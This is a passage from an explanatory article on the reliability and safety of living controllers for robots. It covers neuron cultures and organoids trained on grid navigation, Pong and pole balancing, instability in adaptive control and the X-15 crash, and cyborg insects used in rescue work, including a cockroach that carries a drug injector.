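The chips without cells show that the software couldn't do the task alone. Their score is far below chance, perhaps because a decoder that receives almost no spikes keeps choosing the same action. The shuffled decoding shows that the improvement depended on which region fired, so a general rise in activity would not explain it. But the researchers shuffled old recordings, so this control doesn't establish whether a live culture would have learned the other arrangement.

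In one of the shuffled versions, the researchers swapped left and right but kept "forward" unchanged. About two thirds of the upward trend remained, so the cultures had mainly learned when to move forward.

The feedback rule may explain this. A turn leaves the agent in the same square, where the odour is as strong as before, so even a correct turn may have brought random pulses, and only forward moves could have brought orderly ones. This explanation is inferred from the published rules, and Zhou and colleagues don't offer it themselves. If it is right, the cultures adapted to the feedback they received, which matched only part of the task.

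### Change in the wrong direction

The worst cultures started below chance, and their accuracy fell from 21% to 16%. The chips without cells showed no such decline, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as real biological adaptation that was not aligned with the task.

This failure is more awkward for an operator than dead or silent tissue. The culture was alive and responding, and it received the same kind of feedback as the successful ones, but its choices got worse with no change to the encoder or decoder.

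It is less certain that the feedback caused the decline. The researchers picked the best and worst groups by their scores, which can make random drift look like a trend. If 100 cultures all began at chance and then drifted, some might end at 45% and others at 20%. Sorting them by score afterwards would produce a top group that improved and a bottom group that got worse, even if the feedback did nothing. Tests on chips without cells can't detect this problem because there is no tissue to drift.

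Some evidence also counts against pure drift. Zhou and colleagues ran each shortlisted setting four times, and they report that the best settings produced learning again in different cultures at other times. They don't report repeating the worst settings in the same way. A firmer test would choose the worst settings from one set of trials and measure their trend in another.

The researchers acknowledge that effects might also have carried over from one setting to the next. The cultures rested for two minutes between trials, the same as between episodes, so a culture could begin a new setting while still changed by the last. A robot that switched between tasks might have the same problem.

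### The comparison with software

Zhou and colleagues also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that learns by trial and error. Given the same number of steps, the best cultures earned 1.18 times as much reward as the DQN in the single long run and 1.25 times as much over five episodes. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match them.

The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by testing around 9,500 combinations of settings for the DQN. But 150 steps is very little experience for a DQN. When they allowed it up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75% of the maximum reward. The cultures had not levelled off either, so nobody knows how well they would have performed with more training.

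The task also limits what the comparison can show. The sensor already gives the direction of the food, so a program with three fixed rules (turn left if the food is to the left, go forward if it is ahead, and otherwise turn right) would choose the correct action every time by the measure in the table. The best cultures scored 53% in their last episode. Zhou and colleagues left out rule-based programs because they wanted to compare learning, which is reasonable for their purpose, but a robot designer choosing a controller for this task would still pick the three rules.

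### Pong, and a gel that also improved

The DishBrain experiments gave similar evidence four years earlier. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next 15. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not with nutrient fluid alone, electrically inactive cells of another type, simulated noise, or cultures that controlled the paddle but received no signal about the ball's position.

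In the first five minutes, human cells did worse than the fluid and the simulated noise, but they later overtook both. The researchers suggest that this could be poor initial control or a form of exploration. If a robot's controller behaved the same way, the first minutes of each session could be the most dangerous.

A second set of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Play improved within a session when the feedback was orderly and random pulses. It did not improve significantly when a miss was followed by silence or when the ball simply bounced on, even though the cultures still received signals showing where the ball was. Even the cultures with full feedback didn't get significantly better from one day to the next over three days of testing.

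A rising score doesn't prove that neurons are learning. Strong (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-rich plastic gel to a simulated Pong game, and the gel's performance improved too. Stimulation leaves physical traces in the gel that act as a memory. DishBrain's fluid and non-neural controls partly address this problem, since they show that not every electrically connected material improves in that set-up. But the gel result means every new claim of learning needs its own controls.

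### Balancing a pole, then forgetting how

In the Santa Cruz experiments, organoids grown from mouse stem cells had a harder task. Each one had to push a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Small errors grow quickly in this task, as they would in a walking robot.

*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a 2024 preprint by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, describes tests on 16 organoids. Two neurons received the angle of the pole, and two others determined the push on the cart. A separate group of 5 to 12 neurons received the training pulses between attempts, so the pulses couldn't steer the cart directly.

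The researchers compared no training, pulses to randomly chosen neurons, and pulses to pairs of neurons that an algorithm chose because similar pulses had preceded improvement. They counted a 15-minute session as proficient if its best attempts beat a threshold of about 20 seconds. They took this threshold from the top 1% of a random controller's results.

| Training | Proficient sessions |
| --- | --- |
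| None | 2.3% |
| Random pulses | 4.4% |
| Chosen pulses, alternating with other conditions | 22.8% |
| Chosen pulses only | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's summary of the published study compares 46% with 4.5%, but these figures come from different kinds of experiment. Random pulses always alternated with other conditions, so the fairer comparison is 22.8% with 4.4%, which is still a large difference. Alternating the conditions also helps to rule out slow drift in the organoid as the cause, because drift would affect every condition.

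"Proficient" is a generous label from a safety point of view, because it was based on the 90th percentile of balancing times, and someone standing next to a robot would want to know about the worst tenth. A session could qualify if only a tenth of its attempts passed the threshold, even if the pole fell quickly in all the others.

The same training pulse could help at one time and harm at another, depending on the state of the network. Robbins and colleagues show one pattern of pulses that the algorithm rated highly at first, then lower after a later use led to worse balancing. A designer therefore can't rely on a pulse just because it worked before. The algorithm has to keep checking the effects of pulses, and it can detect that one has become harmful only after performance has dropped.

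The organoids practised for 15 minutes and then rested for 45, and UC Santa Cruz reports that their performance had returned to its starting level after the rest. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks longer-lasting improvement may require organoids with several brain regions. He says the group's aim is medical research and "not to replace robotic controllers".

A robot whose tissue forgot its training would drift, so it could pass a test after practice and fail it after a break. Retraining the robot before each use might restore its average performance, but the earlier test result would then be out of date, as it would be after refitting a decoder.

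### Training or drift?

In other experiments, changes have lasted longer. Pimashkin, Gladkov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive enhancement of learning protocol in hippocampal cultured networks*, used a different teaching method in which they stimulated a culture every 17 to 20 seconds and stopped for five minutes once a chosen electrode recorded a strong enough response. In successful experiments, the culture reached that response sooner as the cycles went on, and the effect was still present four to six hours later.

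Pimashkin and colleagues found that the best version of the method worked in six of nine experiments, and that some cultures never learned. They note that earlier studies had also succeeded about half the time. They had excluded cultures whose responses rose or fell during a preliminary test, so their success rate applies to tissue that was already fairly steady.

Drift makes such results hard to interpret. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, designed their experiments around this problem. Potter had built the first robot controlled by rat neurons a few years before. The team recorded each culture for a control hour, then a baseline hour, then applied strong or repeated stimulation and recorded again. They compared two differences:

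spontaneous change = baseline − control

change after stimulation = after − baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a culture produces 100 spikes per test in the control hour, 110 in the baseline hour and 120 after stimulation. The count rises by 10 before any stimulation and by another 10 after it. An experimenter who skipped the control hour would see only the second rise and might attribute it to the stimulation.

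The team tried several stimulation methods, many of them similar to ones that other laboratories had reported as successful. In all but one, the change after stimulation was no larger than the spontaneous change. The exception produced a small effect in cultures with extra magnesium, which quiets spontaneous bursts. The original paper attributed this effect to a different method of quieting bursts because the team had confused two datasets. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007) reported the mistake in *Correction*.

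Wagenaar and colleagues found that no other group had published a confirmation of any of the earlier laboratories' results. Their findings don't show that those laboratories were wrong, and they say they didn't mean to cast doubt on specific results. Nearly a decade later, the review *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* still called it controversial whether cultures can learn, partly because cultures change on their own.

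The newer studies have stronger evidence of improvement within a session, but they don't entirely remove the problem. None of the controls in the Cortical Labs and Honda study gave live cultures the same pulses at moments unrelated to their performance. That comparison would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of stimulation in general. The pole-balancing study came closer to it by testing random pulses. Cultures did slightly better with these than with no pulses, so some of the benefit may come from stimulation itself, whatever its pattern.

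### Do the cultures control anything?

Some critics think researchers in this field describe their results in terms that are too strong. Bentzen (2016), in *Black boxes on wheels*, argues that researchers had not shown that the culture controlled such robots or had been successfully trained. In the projects he examined, researchers first looked for a pathway that already carried signals reliably across the culture, then wrote software to turn its output into sensible movement. By his account, such a robot would have worked better without the neurons.

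Bentzen tests the word "control" against three meanings. The most demanding, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, requires a controller to be able to drive a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants. The second, from the study of animal movement, requires a higher brain centre that directs lower networks. The weakest, from engineering, requires feedback but no desires, as when a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

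The recent experiments don't meet the first two criteria. Nobody has shown that a culture wants the paddle to reach the ball, and a thin layer of neurons has no higher centre. The case for engineering control is now much stronger. In the navigation task, the score fell sharply without cells, and success depended on activity in the right regions. In the pole-balancing task, the organoid's output determined every push during an attempt. Bentzen's point about efficiency still holds for the navigation task, where three fixed rules would do better than any of the cultures.

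Whether a culture has been "trained" is harder to judge. Bentzen argues that reward and punishment make sense only if researchers know what the learner prefers, and nobody knows this for a culture. The newer studies avoid this problem by measuring whether performance changes. Bentzen also considers a weaker meaning of training, in which stimulation causes a change in response that lasts at least about an hour. Pimashkin's successful cultures meet this definition, but the pole-balancing organoids fail even this one because they had lost their improvement after 45 minutes.

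The DishBrain paper drew criticism for calling its cultures sentient, in the sense of being "responsive to sensory impressions". Thirty researchers objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that it had used the terms in a technical sense, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre had already described the results as scientifically important but "simple" circuit responses.

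A simple circuit response can send a robot the wrong way, so the safety question doesn't depend on whether a culture is intelligent or sentient. But the word "trained" could mislead an operator, who might expect the robot to keep its skill overnight and improve with practice. The experiments so far support neither expectation, because the organoids lost their skill within an hour and some of the navigating cultures got worse.

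## How adaptation can make a control loop unstable

In the grid-navigation study, some cultures seem to have adapted in ways that didn't suit the task. But even when every adjustment is meant to produce the right result, a controller can become dangerous if the adjustments are too large, come too late or depend on a misleading measurement.

Engineers know these problems from adaptive control, the study of controllers that change their own settings during use. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and conventional machines such as aircraft. Experiments on nerve tissue support the narrower claim that feedback can hold one response steady while the tissue changes in other ways.

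### Corrections that are too large

Imagine a robot that carries one end of a stretcher and moves when a rescuer pulls on its handle. Let r be the strength of the pull. The controller multiplies r by an adjustable setting, k, and sends the result to the motors. The robot's gain, b, is how far it moves for each unit of command, so it moves a distance of b·k·r. Let k* be the setting that would produce the right distance. After each movement, the controller corrects k:

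new k = k − γ × (distance moved − right distance) × r

The learning rate, γ (gamma), sets the size of the corrections. The rule multiplies by r because a wrong setting matters more when the pull is strong. Replacing the two distances with b·k·r and b·k*·r gives

(new k − k*) = (1 − γbr²) × (k − k*)

So each pull multiplies the error in the setting by 1 − γbr². The table shows how an initial error of 0.1 changes when γ = 0.5 and b = 1.

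| Pull (r) | Multiplier | After 1 pull | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −3.5 | −0.35 | 1.2 | −4.3 | 15 |

With a gentle pull (r = 1), the error halves at each step. At r = 2 it changes sign at each step without shrinking, and at r = 3 it grows. The error shrinks only while γbr² is between 0 and 2.

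In the bottom row, the rule always corrects k in the right direction, lowering it when it is too high and raising it when it is too low. But each correction overshoots the right setting by so much that the next error is larger than the last.

Test engineers who pulled gently on the handle would see a robot that learned quickly and well. A single hard pull would do limited harm, since two gentle ones would more than undo it (3.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875). But a rescuer might pull hard several times in a row, especially if the robot had just moved the wrong distance. Even gentle pulls would leave the error swinging if a lighter load made the robot move four times as far for each command (b = 4).

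The same arithmetic applies to a decoder that adjusts a weight by this rule during use. There, r is a spike count, so if the culture began to fire three times as many spikes, errors that had been shrinking could start to grow. The standard software remedy is to divide each correction by 1 + r², which at r = 3 changes the multiplier from −3.5 to 0.55.

Tissue has no such setting, because the effect of a training pulse depends on the state of the network. Nobody has shown that synapses follow this formula, so the example is only an analogy for the tissue.

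### Delays and missing details

A delay makes overcorrection more likely. If each correction uses the error from one step earlier, the error shrinks only when γbr² is below 1, half the previous limit. At r = 1.5, the rule removes seven eighths of the error with each pull when there is no delay, but with the delay it produces swings that grow by about 6% per step.

Living controllers can have long delays, such as the 6 to 12 seconds per step in the grid-navigation study.

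A controller can also fail because of unmodelled dynamics, which are movements that the designer's equations leave out, such as the bending of an arm treated as rigid. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) studied how such omissions affect adaptive controllers in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They showed that the equations for the controller's errors contained two parts with infinite gain, meaning that they can amplify a signal without any fixed limit. A smooth, repeating input at certain frequencies could therefore make the controller's settings grow until the loop became unstable.

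The bending arm shows roughly how this happens. If the operator moves the controls back and forth slowly, the tip of the arm follows. At some faster rhythm, the tip lags so far behind that it moves left while the operator is steering it right. In the stretcher example, this is like making b negative. With b = −1 and r = 1, the multiplier becomes 1.5, so each correction moves the setting further from the right value.

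Outside disturbances, which Rohrs and colleagues also studied, can have a slower effect. If something keeps pushing the arm to one side, the controller may go on changing its settings to remove an error that the settings didn't cause.

The paper had already provoked years of discussion, so the journal printed it with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. The problem extended beyond one badly designed algorithm. Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, covers three widely studied families of adaptive controller.

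Engineers responded with several modifications, one of which keeps the adjustable settings within a fixed range. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a version of this modification to prove that a controller can tolerate unmodelled dynamics. The proof covers linear systems that don't change over time and whose internal states the controller can measure. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes adaptive control as now widely used in industry.

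A culture meets none of these conditions. Its neurons fire only above a threshold, its responses drift, and the electrodes record only part of its activity. Limiting the decoder's settings could still reduce the harm from a bad adjustment, but this proof would not guarantee that the whole loop was stable.

### A steady response in a changing culture

Keren and Marom (2014), in *Controlling neural network responsiveness*, used feedback to hold a neuron culture's response steady for hours and then looked at what else had changed. They placed about 450,000 neurons from newborn rats over an electrode array, let them grow for two to three weeks, and then gave the culture a brief electrical pulse every five seconds. Only some pulses set off a burst across much of the network.

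The researchers calculated a response probability, the share of recent pulses that had set off a burst. Older pulses counted for less and less, on a timescale of 250 seconds. Since stronger pulses succeed more often, the computer could steer this probability by changing the pulse voltage:

voltage = baseline + 400 mV × gap + 80 mV × (sum of all gaps so far)

The gap is the target probability minus the measured one. If the target is 50% and the measured value is 45%, the middle term adds 20 millivolts. The last term adds another 4 millivolts after every pulse while the gap stays the same.

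The feedback kept the response probability steady, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 percentage points across 16 sessions with targets from 20% to 70%. Some networks went through two five-hour sessions of feedback. When Keren and Marom replayed the same series of pulses without feedback, or shuffled their order, the response probability fluctuated much more. Keeping it steady therefore required adjusting the pulses to the culture's behaviour, not just varying their strength.

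To examine the wider input–output relation, Keren and Marom divided five-hour sessions into 40-minute periods and measured how often pulses of each strength succeeded. Under feedback, eight of the nine networks became less sensitive, needing stronger pulses to respond as often as before, while the ninth became more sensitive. The relation was less stable with feedback than without it in every comparison. They report that the shift did not fully reverse when the feedback stopped, but they don't show the data for this or say how long the change lasted.

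They suggest that the feedback deprived the cultures of rest. When a network can't respond, the computer strengthens the pulses until it responds again, whereas without feedback the network would stay quiet and recover.

The correlations in first-spike timing between pairs of electrodes also became more widely spread when the target was high. The spread was just as wide when the researchers produced high response rates without feedback, so the high activity itself probably caused this change.

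A monitored quantity can therefore stay stable while the tissue changes elsewhere. An operator watching only the response probability would have seen an almost flat line for five hours. The pulse voltage would have been more informative, because it had to rise as a network lost sensitivity. A robot's display could show both numbers.

Keren and Marom's cultures did not control robots, so the consequences for a robot are inferred. If the feedback failed and the pulses returned to their old strength, a culture that had become less sensitive might respond too rarely to steer. The feedback could also reach a limit, since pulses in this experiment could not exceed 1,000 millivolts without risking unwanted chemical reactions at the electrodes. A robot that reached such a limit might suddenly lose its steady response after the monitored number had looked normal for hours.

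*Control of cortical oscillatory frequency by a closed-loop system* (D'Andola, Giulioni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with similar limits on slices of ferret brain. Software adjusted an electric current once a second to bring a slow natural rhythm to a chosen frequency. It did not change the current when the rhythm was within 10% of the target, and it never let the current exceed 650 microamps, to avoid permanent damage to the slice. The five slices responded differently to the same current, so the researchers measured each slice's response before switching on the feedback.

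### The X-15 crash

In 1967 an adaptive controller contributed to the death of a test pilot, Major Michael Adams. He was flying an X-15, a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, and his was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive control system. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with such a system.

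The MH-96 controller had to work in both dense and very thin air. In thin air an aircraft's control surfaces have little effect, so the controller has to move them further. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain, the strength of its corrections, until the control loop began to oscillate slightly. The controller lowered the gain if the oscillation grew too large and raised it again if the oscillation faded.

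The MH-96 flew 65 times with only two lasting faults that affected its performance, and it made re-entry easier for pilots. But other signals could interfere with its measurement of the oscillation. According to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements often contained the same frequency, which made the gain fall when it should have stayed high. Very large signals overloaded the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain kept rising. On two earlier flights, excessive gain briefly left the pilot without roll control.

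On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing pod began to arc in the thin air and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. According to Thompson and Welsh, the noise repeatedly drove the gain down. The small rockets that steered the aircraft at high altitude switched on when the gain rose to 90% and off when it fell to 60%, so they were off for most of the time above the atmosphere. The cockpit had no indicator to show that they were off.

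The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams switched to a separate manual control for the rockets, but apparently misread the attitude display and turned the aircraft further sideways. The ground controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading and told Adams that the flight was in "real good shape". The aircraft then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in a steep, upside-down dive. NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, says Adams still had a good chance of pulling out and landing. But the violent motion of the spin had masked the oscillation, so the gain had risen to its maximum. As the air thickened, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth as fast as they could move. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost control of both. The aircraft began to break up less than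 20 seconds later.

The adaptive system therefore contributed twice, by switching off the steering rockets and by producing the final oscillation. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) attributes the destruction of the aircraft to the forces from this oscillation. Engineers already knew that the system could oscillate this way but, according to NASA (2015), considered the problem harmless on its own.

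Other causes had nothing to do with adaptation. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor for use at high altitude. Ground controllers saw signs of a malfunction but let the flight continue, and Barshi and colleagues think Adams would very likely have survived if the controllers had stopped the mission. Adams had an extremely high workload and a display with two easily confused modes. He apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, and switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

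The accident board also suspected vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the powered climb or the planned manoeuvres. Thompson and Welsh write that the crash "cannot be attributed solely to the adaptive concept", but they don't excuse the design, because in theory it should have coped with such conditions.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later simulated the flight and found that a modern adaptive controller could recover the aircraft. This is weaker evidence about the real accident because they modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, while Thompson and Welsh trace the fault's main effect to the gain. Also, unlike the real X-15, the simulated one never came out of its spin.

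A living controller could fail in a similar way if its feedback relied on a single signal. In a set-up like Keren and Marom's, if the computer counted electrical noise as spikes, the culture would seem more responsive than it was. The feedback would then weaken the pulses, and the real response would fall. Keren and Marom report no such fault, so this is an inference from the X-15.

### When the decoder or the operator adapts too

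A robot's culture, decoder and operator may all adapt at once. The dangers of this combination are mostly an inference from conventional control.

Suppose the tissue and the decoder both respond to the same error, and each corrects 120% of it. Either one alone would overshoot by a fifth of the error and soon settle. Together they correct 240%, which leaves an error 1.4 times as large in the opposite direction, and the error keeps growing with each correction. An engineer could test the decoder with stable tissue, then the tissue with a fixed decoder, and approve both. Adapting together can also help, since if each corrected 50%, they would remove the whole error in one step.

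Operators also correct errors. Thompson and Welsh explain that a pilot decides what the aircraft should do, moves the stick, and adjusts the movement if the response is wrong. On the X-15, a lot of stick movement could lower the gain and make the aircraft noticeably less responsive. A pilot might then move the stick even more, which could keep the gain low. A rescuer and an adaptive robot could get into the same cycle.

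Two adapting parts can also hide each other's changes. Suppose a culture's output falls by one percentage point a day, and the decoder amplifies it a little more each day to compensate. After 30 days the culture produces 70% of its original output, but the robot moves exactly as it did at first. A technician could then change the robot's movements by making what looks like a routine repair. Restoring the original, tested decoder would make the movements 30% too weak, while keeping the adapted decoder and installing a fresh culture would make them about 43% too strong.

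Rest periods could cause a similar mismatch. If an organoid lost the effects of its training during a break, as the pole-balancing ones did, a decoder that had adapted to the trained organoid would keep its old settings, which might no longer be right.

The operator may also compensate without realising it. A therapist whose robot pulls slightly to the left might learn to hold it to the right and then report that it goes straight, while a colleague who takes over would find that it veers left.

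X-15 pilots lost some of their usual warnings because the control system compensated automatically for changes in airspeed. The aircraft felt solid until just before it went out of control. Thompson and Welsh attribute this not to adaptation but to another feature of the system, which held the aircraft's attitude unless the pilot commanded a change. Adaptation that compensated for a culture's decline could also deprive an operator of warnings.

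Engineers can reduce these problems by letting only one part adapt at a time, or by making one adapt much more slowly. In the earlier example, if the decoder corrected only 10% of the error while the tissue corrected 120%, the error would shrink by 70% at each step. With living tissue, engineers control only the software's share of the correction. The operator will also keep learning, and after adjusting to a living controller's behaviour may misjudge the robot when a fallback controller takes over.

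## Animals as controllers in rescue work

Cyborg insects are living controllers that rescue teams have already used in the field. An insect can already walk, climb and avoid obstacles, whereas cultured neurons have to acquire any useful behaviour in the dish. The electronics on the insect's back only bias its movement, so the operator shares control with an animal that keeps making its own decisions. The evidence on cyborg insects is direct, but it comes from animals weighing between half a gram and about 40 grams.

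### How stimulation steers an insect

A cockroach feels for obstacles with its antennae and senses threats from behind with its cerci, two short feelers at its rear. Engineers put electrodes into these organs to imitate what the insect normally senses. A pulse in the left antenna makes the insect turn right, as if it had touched something on its left. Pulses in both cerci make it hurry forwards. The insect's nervous system then coordinates its six legs to suit the ground. The system needs no decoder, because the animal's own muscles carry out the response.

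Operators can adjust the size of a turn, though not precisely. Le, Phan and colleagues steered Australian giant burrowing cockroaches in *Paraborg* (2026). When they raised the pulse rate from 10 to 50 per second, the average turn grew from 28 to 60 degrees with the left antenna and from 16 to 45 degrees with the right. The pulse rate hardly affected forward speed.

A small difference in surgery can reverse the effect of a command. HTX, Singapore's public-safety technology agency, describes cockroaches that turn right when a pulse reaches the left cercus. In *The Autonomous Pipeline Navigation of a Cockroach Bio-Robot with Enhanced Walking Stimuli* (2023), Ma, Chen and colleagues made Madagascar hissing cockroaches turn left with the same signal. They placed the return electrode 1 millimetre deep, whereas an earlier team had placed it 5 millimetres deep, and they think the current therefore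 passed through different tissue.

### Habituation and fatigue

An insect responds less and less to a repeated signal. Researchers usually call this habituation, meaning that the animal learns to ignore a sensation with no consequences. Damage where the electrode meets the tissue can cause the same decline, but the response recovers with rest only if the cause is habituation.

In Ma and colleagues' cockroaches, turning speed fell by 57% after ten pulses to an antenna at 15-second intervals, and by 34% when the pulses were two minutes apart. The researchers then switched between the antennae and the cerci after every five pulses so that each organ could rest. This gave more than 100 usable turns.

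In *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much less darkling beetles turn as stimulation is repeated. At 18 to 25 pulses per second, a beetle turned 23 degrees on average, and each stimulus reduced the next turn by about 0.64 degrees. At that rate, twenty stimuli would reduce the turn by about 13 degrees, more than half the average.

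Stronger stimulation made this worse, with a loss of 0.80 degrees per stimulus at 34 to 40 pulses per second. The extra turning from a higher pulse rate also shrank, from 17 degrees in the first 12 stimuli to 9 degrees by the 25th to 36th. The beetles' automatic controller set the pulse rate in proportion to the heading error. If a habituated beetle turns too little, the error stays large and the controller raises the pulse rate, which speeds up the habituation.

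Splitting each stimulus into four short bursts made the turns about 52% larger and, at the highest pulse rates, slowed the decline by 30%. With this method the beetles followed a curved path of about 1.1 metres in up to 73% of trials. The trials in which a beetle left the path completely often included many stimuli in a row to the same antenna.

Habituation also depends on where the signal enters the body. *Electrical Stimulation of Coleopteran Muscle for Initiating Flight* (2016) describes beetles that started flying when a pulse was applied directly to a flight muscle. Their average response time differed by less than a third of a second between the first five and last five of ten trials. Stimulating muscles bypasses the senses that habituate, but it gives up some of the help the insect's nervous system provides.

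Fatigue is harder to measure. Ma and colleagues found that carrying a load and receiving stimulation each made their cockroaches breathe out more carbon dioxide. This suggests that steering makes the animal work harder, but an operator can't tell from it how soon the animal will tire. In the beetle trials, the slower successful runs needed about eight consecutive forward stimuli, twice as many as the fast ones, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

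### Individual differences and the insect's own reactions

The five beetles' individual success rates ranged from about 62% to 94%, but each beetle had only about 12 trials. If all five had the same 75% chance of success, luck alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the best and the worst. The burrowing cockroaches' unequal left and right turns, measured over 125 stimuli per antenna, are better evidence that an operator can't assume one setting will suit every animal, or even both sides of the same animal.

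Insects also react to their surroundings and to the stimulation itself. When Le and colleagues used longer pulses, their cockroaches turned violently and tried to remove the electrodes. When the pulse trains lasted 1.5 seconds, the insects often made small turns the wrong way or stopped moving.

The effect of light on the insects' movement is difficult to separate from other causes. In Ma and colleagues' pipeline tests, cockroaches crawled at 5.5 centimetres per second in the open and in bright light, but at 3 centimetres per second in the dark under manual control. The researchers attribute the slower speed to the operator's poor view through lamp-lit video at six frames per second. The insects may also have reacted to the darkness, but this can't be determined from the comparison. Walls can also affect movement, since an insect that touches one gets a real signal that may contradict the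 artificial one. The pipe was wide enough for a cockroach to turn around in, and the automatic controller had to keep correcting the insect's direction.

Osaka University researchers have tried to use such reactions instead of overriding them. In a 2025 system, people set the destination and the cockroach chose its own way around or over obstacles, according to the Davidson Institute. However, the controller could not recognise the terrain, so it sent steering commands while the insect was climbing, which made the insect hesitate, as gHale (2026) explains in *Cyborg Cockroaches Learn to Navigate*.

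In August 2026 the team added a small neural network that uses sensor data to tell flat ground, ascents, descents and holes apart, so that the controller can hold back its steering while the insect climbs. The network was right 92% of the time on recorded data, and an error could bring back the badly timed commands. The university also wants to detect trouble before it becomes visible. Its *AI listens to insect body signals to guide cyborg cockroaches* (Osaka University, 2026) proposes using the insect's internal signals to guide steering, because most existing systems respond only to outward behaviour such as walking or stopping.

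Taking an insect out of its natural environment adds another source of unpredictability. In June 2026 a team in Singapore presented a diving suit for cockroaches. Fan, Kai and colleagues describe the suit in *Underwater Suit-Wearing Cyborg Insect Capable of Hours-Long Diving and Terra-Aqua Travel* as a flexible waterproof shell with a miniature oxygen generator. Scientific American's *Scientists just unveiled 'cyborg' cockroaches that can breathe underwater for hours* gives a diving time of up to three hours. Like a neural culture, the suited insect depends on artificial life support. If its oxygen supply weakens, the insect might respond differently to steering before it stops moving, although this is an inference from physiology.

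### The cockroach with an injector

The University of Queensland's "Paraborg", presented in August 2026, is the closest a cyborg insect has come to medical work. Le and colleagues put a spring-loaded syringe on the back of a burrowing cockroach, intending it to reach a trapped person and inject a drug. A second cockroach can carry a camera so that the operator sees what is happening.

A person steers the insect by remote control and decides when to inject:

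1. The operator brings the cockroach near the target and turns it with weak pulses to one antenna.
2. Pulses to both antennae at once hold it still.
3. The operator triggers the injector. A current heats a wire for about 3.5 seconds until it cuts through a fishing line.
4. The line releases the spring, which shoots the syringe at the target.
5. Inside the syringe, citric acid mixes with potassium bicarbonate. The resulting gas pushes the liquid out through the needle.

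Five cockroaches made five trips each across a flat fabric floor, passing three checkpoints on the way to a block of soft silicone. All 25 trips reached the launch area. The injections then went as follows:

| Outcome | Trials |
| --- | --- |
| Liquid injected with the cockroach's head touching the silicone | 12 |
| Liquid injected from about 5–15 cm away | 6 |
| Syringe bounced off after a launch from about 15–25 cm away | 5 |
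| Cockroach turned suddenly after the trigger, and the syringe hit a wall | 2 |

The University of Queensland's news release *Paramedic cockroaches* reports a 72% success rate, which comes from the 18 successes in 25 trials. It also reports 95% for injections from within 15 centimetres. The paper says "up to" 95% and doesn't state the number of trials behind that figure. The figure would fit 18 successes in 19 trials, which would mean that one of the two sudden turns happened at close range. If both did, the rate would be 90%.

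The 15-centimetre limit also makes the result look better than it is. The launch area extended to 30 centimetres from the target, but all the successes were within the limit and all the bounces were beyond it, so the researchers may have chosen the limit after seeing the results. In two thirds of the successes, the cockroach was already touching the silicone.

Habituation occurred during these trips but didn't stop any of them. When a cockroach no longer responded to stimulation of one antenna, the operator stimulated the other antenna three or four times, and the insect reached the right heading by turning the long way round. If it ignored all the signals, the operator raised the rate by 10 pulses per second. Each cockroach rested for at least half an hour after a trip of about five minutes, so these results don't show how it would respond after an hour of continuous work.

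The two sudden turns matter most for safety. The cockroach moved after the operator ordered the injection but before the syringe left the tube, so having a human make the decision did not prevent the error. Distance made such turns more serious. A syringe aimed at the centre of a target 8 centimetres wide from 5 centimetres away would still hit it after a turn of up to about 39 degrees. From 15 centimetres, a turn of more than 15 degrees would cause a miss, and the steering pulses usually produce larger turns than that.

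Two such failures in 25 trials is a rate of 8%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. The researchers acknowledge that unpredictable movement during launch could be dangerous. They propose using a weaker spring and making the cockroach touch the patient before it injects, or having it press on a patch of microscopic needles instead of shooting a syringe.

No cockroach injected a person. In a separate test without insects, the researchers fixed the injector to a mount 5 centimetres from pig skin, and nine of ten injections worked. The tenth syringe flew in a curve and missed. The syringe hit silicone with a force of about 6 to 10 newtons, more than doctors normally use to insert a fine needle, and Le and colleagues say that their silicone results are not evidence of safe injection into human tissue. They still have to test whether real drugs survive contact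 with the chemicals. The University of Queensland hopes the technology will be used in real emergencies within 5 to 10 years.

### The deployment in Myanmar

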